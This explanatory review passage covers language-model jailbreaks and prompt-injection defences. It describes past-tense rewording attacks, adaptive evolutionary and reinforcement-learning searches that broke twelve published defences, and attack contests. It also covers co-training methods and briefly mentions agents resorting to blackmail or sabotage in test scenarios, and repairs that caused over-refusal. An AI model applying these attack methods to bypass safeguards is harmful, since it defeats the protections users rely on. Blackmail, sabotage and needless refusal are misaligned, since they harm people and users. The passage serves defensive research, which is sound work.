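The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since had time to train on past-tense requests. In the summer of 2025, about a year after the weakness became public, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were particularly vulnerable to past-tense requests in OpenAI's tests.

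*PAST2HARM* (2026) turned the idea into an adaptive attack on models that handle images as well as text. When allowed very few queries, the attack succeeded 26% of the time against GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI image generator. Changing the verbs by a fixed rule worked much less well than having a language model rewrite the request, so the historical framing seems to matter more than the grammar.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which gives the same tree-search results as Franco's study, also tested persuasive rewrites on the newest Claude models, with one attempt each and no feedback. The rewrites succeeded in 3.00% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The comparison is rough because the attempts were not the same for all three models. Against Fable 5.1, the rewrites were almost as effective as a full tree search, which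 reached 8.75%.

These rates are per attempt, so they look much lower than the 2024 rates, which allowed 20 tries. If 20 independent rewrites of each request had the same average success rates, at least one would work on up to 46% of requests for Opus 4.8 and up to 8% for Fable 5. The true figures are probably much lower, because some requests are much harder than others. Newer models seem to resist simple rewording better than GPT-4o did, but it still sometimes works. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a reframed opening message alone got past Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one of five, though these samples are too small to estimate the underlying rates reliably.

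### Why rewording works

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the best-known explanation of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken*, which predates both studies. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways, and used both ideas to design attacks. For each of the 32 harmful prompts they took from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, at least one attack succeeded.

Researchers call one such failure competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its reply agreeably. That instruction is harmless in itself, but a refusal is very unlikely to follow such an opening. When the researchers replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

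The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues showed this with requests written in a computer encoding, which GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read and would sometimes answer.

Competing objectives doesn't obviously explain the past-tense result, because nothing in a past-tense question pushes the model away from refusing. Mismatched generalisation fits better, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion put their attack in this category. Adding the missing examples repaired the failure, as we would expect if their absence had caused it.

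Mismatched generalisation can explain almost any successful rewording after the fact, but it predicts few in advance. Refusal training in English carries over fairly well to other languages, even though they look much further from the training data than a change of tense does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but need separate representations for different tenses. They did not test this. It is also unclear why the past tense worked on 53% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the future tense on only 5%. The training data may have included more requests about future or hypothetical acts, or the model may treat history as less dangerous.

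The explanation would be easier to test with a measure of how far a request lies from the training data. Addepalli and colleagues measured something close to this, the similarity between each question's embedding and that of the original request. Attacks succeeded less often when they required greater similarity, as the explanation predicts. But a stricter requirement also leaves fewer questions to try, which lowers the chance that at least one works even if distance has no effect.

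OpenAI's o1 reasoning models provide some evidence against the simplest version of mismatched generalisation, in which the model fails to detect that a request is harmful. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users see a summary of it. In successful past-tense attacks, the summary often described the request as one that might be harmful, but the model then answered because the question was about history. If these summaries are accurate, the model recognised the problem but misjudged what it was allowed to say. Many questions about past crimes are legitimate, which makes the mistake understandable and may also explain why the repair caused so much over-refusal.

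Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. Once a model has begun to answer, it tends to continue, so one wrong decision at the start produces a complete harmful answer. This doesn't explain why putting a request in the past tense leads to the wrong decision.

Their remedy, training on replies that begin to comply and then refuse, might still help against rewording. Harmful instructions look much the same whether the question was about the present or the past, so a model that could stop halfway would have a second chance to recognise them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion similarly expect filters that check a model's output to be easier to build than a defence against every possible input. Neither rewording study tested a model trained this way.

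### Reasoning about a written policy

A natural way to stop refusals from depending on wording is to teach the model the rule behind them. A rule against helping someone build a weapon, for example, should apply whatever tense the request is in. OpenAI's deliberative alignment takes this approach by training a reasoning model to consider the company's written safety policies before it answers.

The o1 models had training of this kind, but past-tense requests still worked on 78% of the test set for o1-preview and 84% for o1-mini. Their answers were often less useful than other models' answers. Some gave general advice on writing a harmful article instead of the article itself, and others left out the detailed steps. With the Llama judge, whose instructions required specific details, the success rate was 50% for both models.

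Later models did better. In *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, OpenAI (2025) reports that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better than Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models usually had reasoning on too, and in one jailbreak test they did better with it off. Reasoning alone is therefore not enough, and training models on what to reason about may matter more.

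But the two companies' models differ in many other ways, and the tests came from OpenAI, which knew its own models much better. In another test, Claude performed about as well as o3 after OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's errors. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that they describe as trained with deliberative alignment. Combining familiar attack framings raised the number of harm categories in which an attack succeeded from one to five out of seven. Policy reasoning probably helps, but refusals still depend partly on how a request is worded.

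### Repairs that carried over

The strongest evidence that repairs can generalise comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic project in which AI agents did the research. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents received a small open model and one of ten problems to fix, such as jailbreaks, prompt injection or deception. The agents proposed training methods, ran each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the scores to decide what to try next. They could not train on test examples or copy answers from a stronger model.

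For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c_b=\frac{s_b-s_b^0}{1-s_b^0}$$

where $s_b^0$ is the model's result before training and $s_b$ its result afterwards. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. With three benchmarks, improvements of 90%, 90% and 0% have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so a method could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The jailbreak benchmarks covered suffixes, role-play and rewritten requests.

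The best jailbreak method scored 67%. The agents' top methods also improved results for all ten problems on another benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then had another model hold conversations of up to five turns with the repaired models, inventing new scenarios as it went. The repaired models behaved better on almost every problem, and the same methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

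To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, the researchers had agents optimise for only one. On prompt injection, the winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on its own benchmark, but 2.0% on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another. It reached 69.4% on a third, which used agents with tools, so narrow training sometimes carries over by luck.

The jailbreak version of this experiment was larger, with three teams of eight agents. Each team optimised a different benchmark and made clear progress on it. On the three refusal benchmarks that each team had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

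Optimising for one benchmark also increased the incentive to over-refuse. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for over-refusal achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. One rejected method produced a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, the agents would have seen the rejected methods as their best results.

Once a method did reasonably well on all the benchmarks, optimising for higher scores on them did little to improve generalisation. For prompt injection, where conversations were scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. For deception, the winner did no better than the middle method.

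These results are only partly reassuring. The jailbreak method lowered scores on an instruction-following test by roughly ten percentage points, a drop too small to fail the study's check. The tests on unseen benchmarks used models of at most 14 billion parameters. In separate experiments, agents also reduced ten safety problems at once in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. But those agents optimised scores from multi-turn conversations directly, so the scores are weaker evidence that the repairs carry over. In the main experiments, the multi-turn conversations were new and responded to the target, which makes them a better test than a fixed set of attacks. But nobody tested a repaired model against a search that learned from thousands of failures, and most defences fail that test.

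Besides variety, explanations in the training data may also help. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a different failure, in which Claude models acting as agents in fictional scenarios sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the bad option was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

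A much smaller dataset with no such scenarios did equally well. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave careful advice. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of behavioural tests than the models trained on near-copies of the scenarios. Explaining the reasons seems to have taught something more general than showing the correct action did.

These experiments did not involve refusals, so applying their results to jailbreaks is a guess. Still, the past-tense repair seems unlikely to generalise, because it used one kind of rewording and one fixed refusal that gave no reasons. Kutasov and colleagues nevertheless consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak. They object to using it on a symptom of a broader problem, because the test then stops detecting that problem even though it remains.

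## Twelve published defences retested by attackers that adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group of fourteen researchers mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the results of new attack searches against twelve defences for language models. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new searches achieved success rates of 90% or more against nine of the defences and between 71% and 89% against the other three. The paper later appeared at the USENIX Security conference.

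### Four families of defence

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers in the input to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. RPO adds text that its developers tuned, using gradients, to make the model refuse a collection of known attacks.

StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers retrain the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that block text they classify as an attack. The first three filters are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Google has not published how Model Armor works.

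The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the untrusted text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the untrusted text.

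### How the searches worked

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences with an evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks with tools such as email and a calendar. They chose 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro read some earlier attacks, the agent's responses and a critic model's scores, then wrote new attacks eight at a time. The search could query the agent up to 800 times. It grouped attacks by length and variety and kept the best in each group, which should make it less likely to settle on one kind of attack.

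The researchers tested the other four defences with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker was a model with no safety training, and it was given the methods section of the paper describing the defence. It had five attempts per session and received the target's reply and a score after each one. The researchers ran 32 sessions for every test case and updated the attacker with GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. They used gradient-guided search only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, slightly less often than reinforcement learning.

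The table compares fixed attacks with the new searches. The AgentDojo results are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | 0% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
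| Meta SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers can't be used to rank the defences, because they tested each defence on its original benchmark where they could. The figure for Data Sentinel is roughly the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, rather than a success rate in the usual sense, and an undefended model scores about the same.

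### How much the defences helped

A defence has failed if attacks succeed 95% of the time, but to judge whether it helped at all, we need the results of the same search against an undefended model. The next table gives this comparison for the defences that can be added to any agent. The median number of queries counts only successful searches.

| Added defence | Median queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search success, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
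|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 14 | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 14 | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| MELON | 20 | 71% | 58% |
| Model Armor | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 46 | 49% | 39% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two prompt defences were close to useless. The search succeeded every time without a defence and 95% to 99% of the time with one, after about the same number of queries. Spotlighting hardly helped against the fixed attack either, which succeeded 28% of the time with it and 30% without it. (The paper mentions fixed-attack rates "as low as 1%" for the prompt defences, but that figure is for Spotlighting combined with Meta SecAlign.)

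With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack completely, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. Spotlighting cut the search's success to 47%, a drop too large to put down to chance over 80 scenarios. So Nasr and colleagues overstate their case when they write that prompt defences give no improvement over the undefended model. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

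PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, but Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, down from 74%. Protect AI's filter lowered task completion just as much, and the attack search still got past it 90% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine workplace notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate email.

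Combining defences helped somewhat. The search succeeded 64% of the time when Meta SecAlign ran behind PIGuard, compared with 96% against Meta SecAlign alone.

### Models trained to ignore injected instructions

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest of the twelve cases because it describes exactly what its model trained on. The researchers took ordinary examples, each with an instruction and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. They inserted an unrelated instruction from another example into the data. The model should answer the first instruction and ignore the second.

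For each altered input $x$, the original model supplied two answers. The preferred answer, $y_w$, responds to the user's instruction with the clean data, and the rejected one, $y_l$, responds to the inserted instruction. Training by direct preference optimisation minimised

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\beta(m-m_0)}\big),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, $m_0$ is the value of $m$ for the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the user's instruction over the inserted one more strongly than it did before.

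An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that a large model trained this way learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction is often the user's own request, so the model would give no response, and it completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks. When the researchers put about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning instead, the figure rose to 84.5%. The faulty version had overfitted to the position of the training attacks, but it had a perfect score on the benchmark's fixed attacks. The researchers could see the overfitting only because the model failed so many ordinary tasks.

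The corrected version also did well on those attacks, which succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% for the original Llama 3.3 70B. In the retest by Nasr and colleagues, fixed attacks succeeded 5% of the time and the new search succeeded 96% of the time. A successful search needed a median of 37 queries, compared with 14 for the original Llama. Training on simple insertions therefore slowed the search but rarely stopped it. Chen and colleagues had called the model an initial step, not a solution to prompt injection.

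StruQ, on which this work builds, puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to obey only the instruction channel. The trained attacker succeeded in every case, usually with text that imitated a system message. This suggests that the model still decided what to obey partly by how the text looked, not just by its channel.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had found the same pattern seven months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, using a much smaller agent built on Vicuna 7B. Training the model on attacks cut their success rate from 56% to 12%, but a new gradient-guided search brought it back above 50%. The training data contained only attacks that the model had already resisted, paired with its own good responses. This meant that nobody had to write the right answers, but it left out the attacks that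 had succeeded, from which the model had most to learn.

### Circuit Breakers did not train on attacks

Nasr and colleagues put Circuit Breakers in the same family and say, not quite accurately, that all three methods train on adversarial examples. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* specifically to avoid overfitting to known attacks. They reasoned that attackers have endless ways to ask for a harmful answer, but that the model must pass through similar internal states to write one. If training disrupts those states, it shouldn't matter how the attacker asked.

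Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's internal activations on a text $x$, and $h(x)$ those of the model in training. The method uses two losses:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}=\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{keep}}=\lVert h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert$$

Here $x_s$ is a harmful text and $x_r$ is a harmless one. The first loss reaches zero when the new activations on harmful text are at right angles to the old ones, which stops the model from continuing the text sensibly. The second loss keeps the activations on harmless text unchanged. For models that already refused well, the researchers often removed the harmful request and trained on the answer alone.

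In ten early tests on Llama 3 8B, including plain requests, the method cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. Some of these tests searched for attacks against the defended model itself, using methods such as GCG, a gradient-guided suffix search, and an attack on the embeddings that no user could carry out. No test had a success rate above 10%. But human testers later broke the method on about half of the requests they tried, and the trained attacker in the retest succeeded on all of them.

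Overfitting to training attacks can't explain this, because the model had hardly seen any. A new attack may lead the model to a harmful answer through internal states that the training texts never produced. The method would then have a form of adversarial training's weakness, because it would cover only the harmful states in its examples. Nobody has checked whether the successful attacks work this way. Zou and colleagues also chose the method's settings by testing them on fixed attacks from HarmBench, which can also fit a defence to known attacks.

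The tests that Circuit Breakers passed used standard attack programs as published. The attacker that broke it had information about the defence and was rewarded based on the defended model's responses. Running a new search against a defence is therefore still a weak test unless someone has adapted the search to that defence.

### Whether the search has to run during training

Nasr and colleagues interpret the trained models' failures as a repeat of what happened with image classifiers. Those classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers searched for new attacks throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack the search could produce.

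Their experiments do not test whether this holds for language models, because none of the three training defences ran a strong search during training. Two earlier cases give it some support. MixAT was about twice as robust when its attack search ran during training. R2D2, which also ran a search during training, resisted the attack it was trained against well but resisted other attacks poorly.

Data Sentinel is a harder case for the claim. Its developers trained the detector against an attacker, using a min-max objective, and reported almost no missed attacks. The new attacker did poorly at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them until it could redirect the model in every case. Presumably it succeeded because it could write inputs that the training attacker could not.

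Searching for attacks during training therefore looks necessary but far from sufficient. The kinds of attack the search covers matter more than the fact that it is run, because a developer can always run it but cannot easily make it cover everything a person might write.

### People against automated search

The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Contestants wrote text that an agent would read during its task and watched its reasoning and actions live. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter attacks earned more points, so they kept revising attacks that already worked.

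People in the contest eventually beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios also used to test the automated search, people succeeded on all 29 and the search on 20 (69%). The comparison favours the people, because a scenario counts as broken if anyone broke it, and up to about 500 people tried each one. The search ran only once per scenario, although its results varied a lot from run to run.

Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So in 2025 the automated search was about as good as a dedicated individual, but it couldn't match a crowd. Since then, some automated attackers have overtaken human testers.

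The contest ran each task with and without a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. PromptGuard also appeared to raise the success rate on most models. These results don't establish that the defences help attackers, because contestants chose what to attempt and could reuse an attack that had worked on the undefended version. MELON was the only defence that lowered the success rate on nearly every model, for example from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on.

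Attackers have also broken more recent models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a prompt injection contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded against all of them.

### How strong an attacker is fair

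Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether the defences work, rather than how many resources an attacker needs to break them. They use encryption to answer the possible objection that an attacker with unlimited resources can break anything. Encryption is secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary processors is not secure in that sense.

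The evolutionary search needed few queries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. Training an attacker takes more resources, but only two of the twelve results, those for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, both come from reinforcement learning and reach 100% attack success.

A more serious objection is that the search used the agent's responses and, when it faced a filter, the filter's confidence score. Someone who hides an instruction in a stranger's email sees neither. Tests of the MELON defence give some idea of how much such knowledge helps. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 95% of the time with exact details of how MELON works, and still succeeded 76% of the time even with no information about the defence.

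An attacker can also practise on their own copy of a product before targeting someone else's. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested this by replaying 62 successful attacks on three leading models, unchanged, three times against every model. The attacks succeeded in 67.2% of replays against the model they came from, but only 11.8% against the others. Practice therefore helps mainly when the attacker's copy runs the same model as the target. A static test that uses attacks from other models can also make a model look much safer than it is.

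Another complaint is that for each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to beat it. They answer that one successful adaptive attack is enough to show that a defence isn't robust. This seems right, since attackers can choose their methods too.

Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences on small agents, and attacks tailored to each one succeeded more than half the time. One defence blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, which catches the gibberish that gradient-guided search tends to produce. An unadapted search succeeded against it 24% of the time on the Vicuna agent, and a search modified to write more natural text succeeded 76% of the time. Another defence paraphrases incoming text to break up the gibberish. On an agent built on Llama 3 8B, adaptation raised the success rate against it from 8% to 54%. The attacker had full access to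 the models' weights, and the study did not test defences in combination.

Realistic attackers may also have fewer attempts, and simple defences look better under that limit. Jain and colleagues pitted Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against one another in 945 contests across 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds, and the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. The attacker's win rate against each defender was as follows.

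| Defender | First round only | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues, for ICML 2026, gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Some of the increase could come from repetition alone. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 independent tries about 14% of the time, which is close to Gemini's figure. To test this, the researchers gave attackers 15 tries on three scenarios and let only some of them see their earlier attempts. Those attackers won 13 of 36 contests, while the others won none. Most of the later successes therefore probably came from learning.

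These rates are much lower than those in the 2025 retest. The limited budget is one obvious reason, since success was still rising at round 15. The models and scenarios also differ, and the attackers were safety-trained models that sometimes refused to attack.

With so few rounds, even adding one paragraph of instructions to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it cut the attack success rate on six scenarios from 40.7% to 25.9%. Successes fell from 23 in 90 to none in two scenarios where the attacker invented some authority, but stayed at 18 in 45 in one where the attacker tried to extract a password. In a separate test, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%.

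Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument for filters, which they call limited but useful because they stop some unsophisticated attackers. Their results support this only for certain defences. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, but PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced its success rate. A developer who wants protection from unsophisticated attackers still has to check that a defence provides it.

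The resources a test should give an attacker depend on how the result will be used. If a company wants to say that its agent can safely read untrusted email while holding the user's passwords, the test should be as strong as possible, because one successful attack is enough to do the damage. If it wants to estimate how many accounts attackers will compromise next month, the test should set realistic limits on attackers' resources and account for how often they get caught. The retest of the twelve defences was only the first kind of test, and they failed it.

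Developers who test their own defences may stop too early even when they adapt the attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen image-classifier defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and Carlini also worked on the 2025 retest paper, which advises developers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand and to make it easy for others to try. It also warns against tuning a defence to survive the retest's searches, since that would again fit the defence to known attacks.

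### Defences outside the model

The retest left out one class of defence, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so the text cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped these systems because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Five of the fourteen researchers had helped to develop one such system, CaMeL, so they knew its limits well but also had some stake in the approach.

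*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider group of systems that enforce a fixed policy on the agent's actions from outside the model. Several reportedly stop nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. AgentDojo comes only with fixed attacks, so these results need the same scrutiny as the earlier ones. But a fixed policy isn't trained on examples of attacks, and an attacker has to find a gap in the policy rather than a wording the model has never seen.

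Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published the same month as the retest, is a simpler version of this idea. It assumes that models cannot yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, so it allows an agent at most two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise. An agent that reads strangers' emails and the user's files but cannot send anything may still follow injected instructions, but it can't pass the files on.

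Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, discussed both papers in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and called Meta's rule the best practical advice available. Nasr and colleagues hope that stricter testing will lead to reliable defences, but Willison does not expect any soon because the twelve failed so completely.

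## Active Attacks and self-play: retraining the defender while the attacker searches

Three of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke retrained the model, but none of the three ran a strong attack search during training. Co-training includes such a search, with the developer updating the attacker and the defender alternately or together so that each faces the other's latest version. Several groups have tried this on small open models since 2025. Their defenders often resist unfamiliar attacks better than models trained on a fixed collection of attacks, but new searches still find attacks that work.

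### Making old attacks stop paying

*Active Attacks* describes a simple version. The attacker, a small language model called Qwen2.5-1.5B, is trained as a GFlowNet to produce each attack $x$ in proportion to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, the same optimum as in DeepMind's experiment. The reward $r(x)$ is the probability, according to the classifier Llama Guard 2, that the target's reply is harmful.

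Training runs in five rounds. In each round the attacker writes prompts, the target answers them, and the classifier scores the replies. Prompts whose replies score above a threshold go into a permanent archive. At the end of the round, the researchers collect refusals by instructing the target to refuse each archived prompt, then fine-tune it to give those refusals without the instruction. They then reset the attacker to its starting weights, erase its record of recent attempts, and start the next round against the retrained target.

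Retraining the target changes which attacks the attacker should produce. In the earlier example of two kinds of attack with rewards 0.9 and 0.8, a weak drift penalty lets the first kind make up nearly all of the ideal attacker's output. If the retrained target refuses most attacks of that kind, so that their reward falls to 0.1, the second kind makes up nearly all of the output instead. The attacker needs no novelty bonus to switch, because attacks the target has learned to refuse now get little reward.

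The reset helps because an attacker that has settled on one kind of attack rarely tries others, so it would be slow to discover that another kind now works better. The archive keeps the attacks found before each reset. After the last round, Active Attacks trains a final attacker to imitate the whole archive, and fine-tunes the original target on 1,024 of its prompts. Keeping the target that had already been repaired five times was an alternative, but that version might have been better defended against the most recent attacks than against earlier ones.

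The repairs added only 1 hour 18 minutes, or 6%, to a training run of about 22.5 hours. They also made the attacks more varied in subject. The published examples from each earlier method fall into only one of the classifier's 11 categories of harm, while those from Active Attacks cover six. Variety stopped increasing after about five rounds. The researchers conclude that five rounds are enough, but an attacker of this size may have found everything it could.

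### Trying one method's attacks on another's defence

To compare methods, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the same target on attacks from different attackers, then tested every copy on every attacker's prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Target trained on attacks from | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Novelty bonuses | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
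|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| Novelty bonuses | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

This directly measures overfitting to known attacks. Each trained target stops nearly all the attacks from its own source, so a developer who tested only those would conclude that every method works. The other columns show how much of that resistance carries over to attacks from other sources. The model, the fine-tuning procedure and the number of training prompts stay the same, so the difference comes from the training attacks. The target trained on attacks found by ordinary reinforcement learning blocked nearly all the prompts from its own attacker, but let through 55% of those from Active Attacks.

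The paper's headline figure is less informative. The paper reports that Active Attacks improves cross-attack success "from 0.07% to 31.28%", a gain of more than 400 times. Both numbers are for the smallest target, but they measure attacks in opposite directions. Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against the GFlowNet-trained copy, and GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained with Active Attacks. The ratio is huge mainly because 0.07% is close to zero. The 31.28% figure is also unstable, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points over three runs.

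Some of the asymmetry comes from the design. The first round of Active Attacks is an ordinary GFlowNet search, so its archive includes attacks of that kind. This advantage is legitimate, but it makes the GFlowNet an easy test. The test also replays prompts collected earlier, so a new attacker trained against the finished model might do much better than 0.4%.

The target model may also have learned to refuse harmless questions. The published examples of successful attacks include a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the classifier labelled as specialised advice. Because the method trains the target to refuse everything in the archive, such mistakes train it to over-refuse. The target kept its abilities on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but none of these measures whether it still answers harmless questions that sound risky.

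### Self-play as a game

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced these long rounds with continuous updates. A single model plays both attacker and defender, and each training step updates it on games it has just played against itself.

The attacker receives a plain request and rewrites it. It should make a harmful request harder to recognise without changing its aim, and make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender sees only the rewritten request. Both roles reason privately before writing. A classifier then decides whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the defender's reply was harmful, and whether that reply was a refusal.

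The defender earns points for harmless replies, and also for refusing harmful queries and answering harmless ones. It loses points for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is always the negative of the defender's.

| Query | Reply | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 |
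| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 |

Smaller rewards keep both roles to the required format and encourage the attacker to preserve the harmfulness or harmlessness of the original request.

Setting these smaller rewards aside, this is a zero-sum game:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here the attacker $\pi_A$ chooses a query $x$, the defender $\pi_D$ chooses a reply $y$, and $r$ is the judge's score. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

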